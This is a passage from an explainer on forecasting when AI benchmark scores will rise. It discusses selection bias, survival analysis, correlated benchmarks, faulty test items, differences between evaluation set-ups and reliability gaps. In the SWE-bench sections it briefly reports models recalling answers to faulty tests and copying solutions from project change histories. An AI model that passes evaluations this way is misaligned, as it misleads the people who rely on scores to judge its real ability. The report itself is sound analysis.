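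AI could still surprise people, because the study counts only jumps of at least ten years' progress, which is an enormous amount when progress is fast. A time horizon that doubles every seven months would have to grow more than 100,000-fold at once to qualify. A jump of 18 months' progress would throw off most forecasts, but the study would not count it.

The choice of scale also affects how large a jump appears. The 2024 climb on ARC-AGI-1, one of the best-known leaps in AI, equalled more than 56 years of earlier progress when measured in percentage points for OpenAI's models alone, but only about nine years in log-odds for all AI systems. Those nine years came in two steps of between four and five years each, so the climb was not a discontinuity by that measure.

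The study has a more serious limitation for tasks on which AI still scores zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that its base rate excludes cases where a measure first rises above zero. With no earlier progress for comparison, such a step would count as infinitely many years of progress. It also happens once for every measure that starts at zero, so counting these steps would give no information about when the next one will come.

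AI Impacts doubts that anything important begins at a high level without warning, because some broader measure will usually have been rising already. The first aeroplane took the number of aeroplanes from zero to one, but people had long been travelling faster and higher by other means. For an AI task, the broader measure might be a capability score or success on shorter versions of the task. If that measure is rising while the score on the task itself stays at zero, a first success will be less surprising, although its date will still be uncertain.

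## Limits of reasoning from past benchmarks

The base rates in earlier sections come from benchmarks that designers chose to build and developers chose to report. Some of these benchmarks contain faulty questions, and a high score on any of them does not guarantee reliable work. These problems can move a forecast by months or years, but forecasters can estimate the size of most of them and correct for them at least roughly.

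### Which benchmarks people build and report

Benchmark designers usually want tasks that AI systems fail at now but might manage before long. A test on which every system will score zero for ten years can't be used to compare models, so there is little reason to pay for one. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, Greg Burnham recommends giving a sample task to a coding agent before building a benchmark, to see how far it gets. In MirrorCode, a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski had meant the benchmark to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before it was released.

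Past benchmarks probably under-represent tasks that AI is nowhere near doing, which makes the typical waiting time look too short. But in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham suspects that benchmarks attract attention when top models score poorly on them. If so, a list of famous benchmarks would make AI look worse at new tasks than it is.

Climbing times depend more on what developers do after a benchmark appears. Developers have good reason to report tests on which their new model beats the old one, and to collect training data for those tests. Akhtar and colleagues kept a benchmark from developers' reports only if at least five reports used it. They acknowledge that their sample may favour widely adopted benchmarks and that published results may be selective. In their sample, the number of reports using a benchmark had almost no correlation with its saturation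 (0.05). This is mildly reassuring, but the sample mostly lacks benchmarks that developers tried once and dropped.

Of the seven sets of scores that began in 2024 or later, five (71%) rose fast enough for Weil's rule. Selective reporting could make this share too high. If fast climbs were twice as likely as slow ones to be noticed, the true share would be 56%, and if they were three times as likely, 45%. In general, if a list contains F fast climbs and S slow ones, and fast climbs were k times as likely to get onto it, the true share of fast climbs is F/(F + kS).

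Nobody knows the real value of k. A forecaster can avoid guessing it by listing every benchmark with a frontier score between 5 and 10% on a given date, then following all of them, including those that developers stop reporting.

### Climbs that have not finished

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how long scores on a benchmark take to rise from 10% to 60%. Averaging only the benchmarks that have reached 60% gives too short a time, because the slow ones are the most likely to still be below 60%. The next table shows ten invented benchmarks, all of which have reached 10%. It gives the time from 10% to 60% for those that have reached 60%, and the time since reaching 10% for the rest.

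| Invented benchmark | Months | Reached 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | yes |
| B | 8 | yes |
| C | 9 | not yet |
| D | 10 | yes |
| E | 12 | yes |
| F | 14 | not yet |
| G | 16 | yes |
| H | 20 | yes |
| I | 24 | not yet |
| J | 30 | not yet |

The six completed climbs took 12 months on average, with a median of 11. Including the other four at their lengths so far raises the average to 14.9 months, which is still too low because those four are not yet complete.

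Survival analysis solves this problem. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958 counts each unfinished case until its last observation, then drops it from the calculation. At six months, one of ten climbs finishes, so 90% remain. At eight months, one of the remaining nine finishes, which leaves 90% × 8/9, or 80%. Benchmark C then drops out, so the next climb to finish is one of seven rather than eight.

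| Month | Climbs under observation | Share still below 60% afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 90% |
| 8 | 9 | 80% |
| 10 | 7 | 69% |
| 12 | 6 | 57% |
| 16 | 4 | 43% |
| 20 | 3 | 29% |

The share of climbs still below 60% falls under half at 16 months, so the median climb takes 16 months, not 11. The chance of reaching 60% within a year is 43%. A forecaster who looked only at completed climbs would have put it at 67%, since four of those six took a year or less.

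The method assumes that unfinished climbs will finish at the same rate as the others. This fails if people stop testing models on a benchmark because its scores have stalled. Akhtar and colleagues found that many leaderboards are out of date and omit new models, and they excluded benchmarks without recent results, so some stalled climbs are probably missing. In the invented example, the possible error is limited because the median would be 13 months if all four unfinished climbs reached 60% tomorrow, and between 16 and 20 months if none ever did.

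A survival analysis of the real sample would need the date on which each benchmark became saturated. Akhtar and colleagues collected the scores at a single point in time, so their data show that 31 of the 60 benchmarks were still unsaturated, but not when the other 29 became saturated. Forecasters can partly get around this by comparing rates of improvement in log-odds, as in the earlier table of eleven sets of scores, because a rate can be calculated before a benchmark is saturated.

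### Benchmarks that rise together

Sixty benchmarks contain much less information than sixty independent cases, because the same models and training methods raise scores on many of them at once. Suppose that climbing times on n benchmarks all have variance s², and that each pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then

s²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n,

compared with s²/n if they were independent. The n benchmarks are therefore worth only

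n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 60 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 60/30.5, or about two. Ten benchmarks would already be worth 1.8, so the other fifty add almost nothing. If climbing times have a standard deviation of eight months, the standard error of their average is 5.7 months, not the one month that a forecaster would calculate for 60 independent cases.

No study has measured the correlation between climbing times, so 0.5 is an assumption. But there is good evidence that scores on different benchmarks move together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that the first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models. In Burnham's analysis of benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, the first component explained about half.

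If all n benchmarks vary equally and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the first component's share of the variance is [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, which is one divided by the effective number of independent cases. A share of 50% corresponds to two cases, and a share of 80% to 1.25.

Both shares come from principal component analysis and may overstate how much the benchmarks have in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that this method treats all variation as shared and makes no allowance for errors specific to one test. Some of those errors therefore end up in the capability estimates.

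Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank models and reports a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that including models from widely separated years raises these figures, since a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any test. Two benchmarks can also rank models in the same order while their scores rise at very different speeds, so the correlation between how long scores take to rise on each benchmark could be well below 0.73.

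Agreement between two measures of progress is weaker confirmation than it seems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that benchmarks are "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that designers choose tasks to suit the models of the day. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons both accelerated in 2024, but a shared flaw in how people build tests could have contributed to both accelerations.

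How much this matters for a new task depends on why scores move together. Burnham describes two possibilities. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability determines how well models do at everything, so improving it raises all scores. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. He considers the coding strength and mathematical weakness of Claude models modest evidence for the contingent case.

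More recent models are also stronger in some areas than in others. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the institute's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. If the two scales are comparable, the six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

If benchmark scores rise together because they reflect a general capability, a forecaster could apply their average rate of improvement to a task that no developer has worked on, but if they rise together only because developers worked on all of those tasks, the neglected task might not improve at all. Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual task and checking whether the scores follow general capability, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Until someone establishes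 which explanation is right, forecasters should count benchmarks from the same period as roughly one case, and add cases from other periods and fields.

### Faulty questions

Faults in a benchmark can make scores too low or too high, and SWE-bench Verified has examples of both. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the company found the faulty tests behind the benchmark's ceiling of about 84%. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

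In 35.5% of those problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one case, they checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description did not name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, a rate of 0.7 log-odds units a year. If the benchmark's faults limit scores to 84%, the rate measured against that ceiling is 2.3 units a year, so the faults could explain most of the apparent slowdown.

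Models can pass a faulty test if they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a required setting from the software's release notes. When OpenAI tested models from three developers, all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The 31 problems make up 6% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

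OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with human supervision found that 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some had tests that were too strict, while others had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

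The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or 3.9 log-odds units a year, which easily meets Weil's rule. Only about 70% of the benchmark's tasks are sound, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Dividing its score by a ceiling of 70% would give a result above 100%.

A forecaster can still calculate limits on the share of sound tasks that models solved. At the start, they solved at most 33% (23.3 divided by 70). At the end, they solved at least 72%, even if they also passed every broken task. The log-odds therefore rose by at least about 2.4 units a year, just below the 2.6 that the rule requires. The true rate is probably higher, because this minimum assumes that models failed every broken task at first and later passed them all.

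When a benchmark's owner corrects it, forecasters can rescale the old scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and left 338 problems in the set. Epoch AI puts the first version's error rate at 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 40% in Tier 4, and rescales the old scores in its capability index. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, says that the corrected scores are higher across the board and that the ranking of models is largely unchanged.

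If the errors limited Tier 4 scores to 60%, the 5% at launch was about 8% of the achievable maximum. The climb to 97.6% would then be 5.2 log-odds units a year instead of 5.7, which makes little difference to the forecast. Such errors matter most when a score is close to the ceiling.

### The same model with a different set-up

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that adds OpenAI's own features for retaining reasoning and condensing histories, which had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. ARC Prize tested Astra in both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort.

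| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, switching from the standard set-up to one with OpenAI's features raises Astra's score by 3.7 log-odds units, which is almost eight months of progress even at the rate of FrontierMath Tier 4. With those features, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the standard set-up.

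There is no fixed correction for such differences. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, from 13.3% to 38.3%, but this was a gain of only 1.4 log-odds units. The two models played different sets of games, but the gap suggests that a stronger model may also make better use of a good set-up.

Comparing scores from different set-ups can create a false trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the press, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% on a non-standard set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. That comparison implies a gain of 9.4 log-odds units. When both models used the standard set-up, the gain was 3.0.

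OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure. It fairly represents what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools, but forecasters can't use it to extend a trend of standard scores. ARC Prize now publishes both this figure and the standard score, so forecasters can keep two trends and use the one that matches their question.

### The gap between 50% and 80% reliability

A system that succeeds half the time at a task may still be a long way from doing it reliably. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.4 doublings, so the 80% time horizon would take about 14 months to reach 4 hours and 49 minutes if it doubled every four months.

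Higher standards lead to longer delays. Between those two points, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.5 each time task length doubles. The next table extends the same curve to stricter standards.

| Required success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 | Delay after reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27 minutes | 14 months |
| 90% | about 7 minutes | 22 months |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | 29 months |
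| 99% | about 7 seconds | 45 months |

Only the first row is based on METR's measurements. A curve that fits well around 50% can be wrong at 99%, where a few faulty or ambiguous tasks could account for most of the failures. Progress since then has also been faster than this calculation implies. By May 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours, more than twice what four-month doubling from 27 minutes would have given, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

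A system needs to be more reliable when its mistakes are harder for people to catch. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, checking an AI's attempt takes ten minutes, and the person does the job from scratch if the attempt fails. Using the AI saves time on average if it succeeds more than one-sixth of the time. If checking takes 45 minutes, it has to succeed more than three-quarters of the time. If nobody can check the work before it has consequences, the system may need to succeed almost every time.

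### Self-driving cars

Driving shows how much time can pass between a high score and a dependable service. In March 2004, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles through the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best covered just over seven miles of the roughly 140-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a similar course. The best result, measured crudely by distance covered, rose from about 5% to 100% in 19 months.

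Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open a service without safety drivers to the general public until 15 years later, in October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. The desert course had no city traffic or pedestrians, so success there did not prove that a car could handle either. A car that drives safely on most days still fails as a product if it causes a serious accident every few months.

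The remaining improvement was in reducing rare failures, which barely changes a percentage score. If Tesla's software takes 20 months per doubling, as METR estimates, making failures a thousand times rarer would take ten doublings, or nearly 17 years. At four months per doubling, the pace for software time horizons, it would take a little over three years. A forecaster should first choose an acceptable failure rate, then estimate progress towards it from data on failures where they exist.

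### Benchmark scores and real work

Office work has a similar gap, although mistakes there are usually easier to correct. OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks with human graders, partly as an early indicator of automation. In the *Epoch After Hours* discussion, Burnham described the benchmark as close to saturated, and Adamczewski said that productivity statistics did not seem to show a matching effect.

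Burnham would take a high score on GDPval as evidence that people can hand self-contained tasks to AI, which matches his own experience with written reports. Each GDPval task comes with the documents it requires, and the answer is usually a single document. Real jobs involve finding out what someone wants, locating the right information and working with other people. A colleague compared GDPval tasks to fixing bugs, which AI has largely taken over without replacing software engineers.

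Results on the Remote Labor Index were very different at the time of the podcast. Failures were often obvious. For example, one system asked to draw the Superman logo produced an unrecognisable blob. A forecaster who had judged digital work by GDPval alone would have thought AI had nearly mastered it, but AI was near the first threshold on the Remote Labor Index.

MirrorCode shows how much precise instructions and feedback help. A model recreating a program can run the original any number of times and compare the output with its own. Models have recreated a program of about 16,000 lines that Adamczewski guesses would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. In METR's test, models failed at designing new AI evaluations, a task that offers no such check. The two results come from different kinds of work, so a forecaster should ask which one the new task resembles rather than average them.

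Adamczewski says that if he had known in 2020 that AI would score 50% on GPQA, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than have occurred. Burnham replies that investment in AI and the revenue from it have been enormous, so the benchmarks correctly indicated that something important was happening, though not how soon or in what form. They disagree partly about which effects to count. For forecasting useful work by AI, the safest evidence is a trial on the work itself, with the same documents, tools and standards as the person who does it now.

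### When the causes of progress change

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that its causes will continue. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast does not account for the causes of past growth, and Burnham expects broad improvement to last only as long as growth and investment do.

Slower growth in training compute would delay gains on a benchmark, and the delay can be roughly estimated. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, the main components of ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each model family. In the growth figures from *Astral Codex Ten*, compute contributed about 54% of total growth on that scale, and better algorithms contributed the rest. If compute grew 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, a gain that would have taken 12 months would take about 16. If compute stopped growing, the same gain would take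 about 26 months. The delay would be longer if algorithms also improved more slowly, which is likely, because researchers need compute to test new ones.

New methods have had the opposite effect. Burnham counts three sudden improvements: in language tasks around the time of GPT-4, in mathematics with reasoning models, and most recently in coding agents. Their effects varied by benchmark. Reasoning models saturated some mathematics tests immediately, while GPQA lasted about two years.

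Three jumps in roughly three years suggest a rate of about one a year. If jumps occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 12 months is 63%. With only three cases, though, the 95% interval for that chance runs from about 19% to 95%, and nobody can say in advance which tasks the next jump will help.

Developers can also slow progress deliberately. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

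When one company pauses, the effect on the frontier score is limited by how close its rivals are. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Without Astra, the public frontier would have been two points lower, which is less than two months of progress at 14 points a year. The delay would grow if OpenAI stayed out for longer and its rivals improved more slowly than OpenAI would have. A pause by all the leading developers would delay the frontier by at least the length of the pause. Forecasters should specify whether they mean public models, because a company may keep using a model it has not released.

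### Adjusting a forecast

Suppose scores on a benchmark have just reached 10%, and a forecaster wants to know when they will reach 60%. The forecaster's only cases are the ten invented climbs. The next table applies the corrections for unfinished cases, selection and faulty tests in turn.

| Correction | Median climbing time |
|---|---|
| None (completed climbs only) | 11 months |
| Include unfinished climbs | 16 months |
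| Count slow and unfinished climbs twice, for selection | 20 months |
| Allow for a ceiling of 84% on the new benchmark | 22 months |

The third row assumes that climbs of a year or less were twice as likely to get onto the list as longer ones. Without evidence of such a bias, a forecaster should leave the median at 16 months and widen the range to include 20 months. The last correction applies only if the new benchmark has more faults than the old ones, because the old benchmarks' climbing times already include the effect of their faults.

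Dependence among past cases is a reason to widen the forecast range without moving its centre. With a standard deviation of eight months across past cases, a forecaster who had 60 independent cases would give a new climb a standard deviation of 8.1 months. If those 60 cases provide only as much information as two independent ones, and the new benchmark belongs to a period with different influences, the forecast's standard deviation is 9.8 months, about a fifth more.

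A change in the causes of progress can have a larger effect. The rate of capability growth roughly doubled in 2024, so a forecast could reasonably include one case in which it doubles again and one in which it halves. The 22 months would then become 11 or 44. The forecaster should give each case a probability instead of averaging them into a single rate.

A forecast of when AI will do a task reliably should include a separate delay. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, going from 60% to 80% success takes about ten more months, for a total of 32. The delay should be much longer for work that nobody can check in time. Work that differs from the benchmark should be tested separately.

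Most of these corrections make the forecast later, even though most of the past forecasts in the earlier comparison were already too late. This is consistent because the corrections are for times taken from other benchmarks, while many of those forecasts did not account for a change in the rate of progress. Only the corrections for faults and reliability should be applied to a trend from the benchmark's own scores. If the score in this example rose from 10% to 25% in the first four months, with the same set-up and enough questions to rule out luck, a forecast based on its own rate of progress would put 60% less than six months away. That would be much better evidence than the 22 months taken from other benchmarks.
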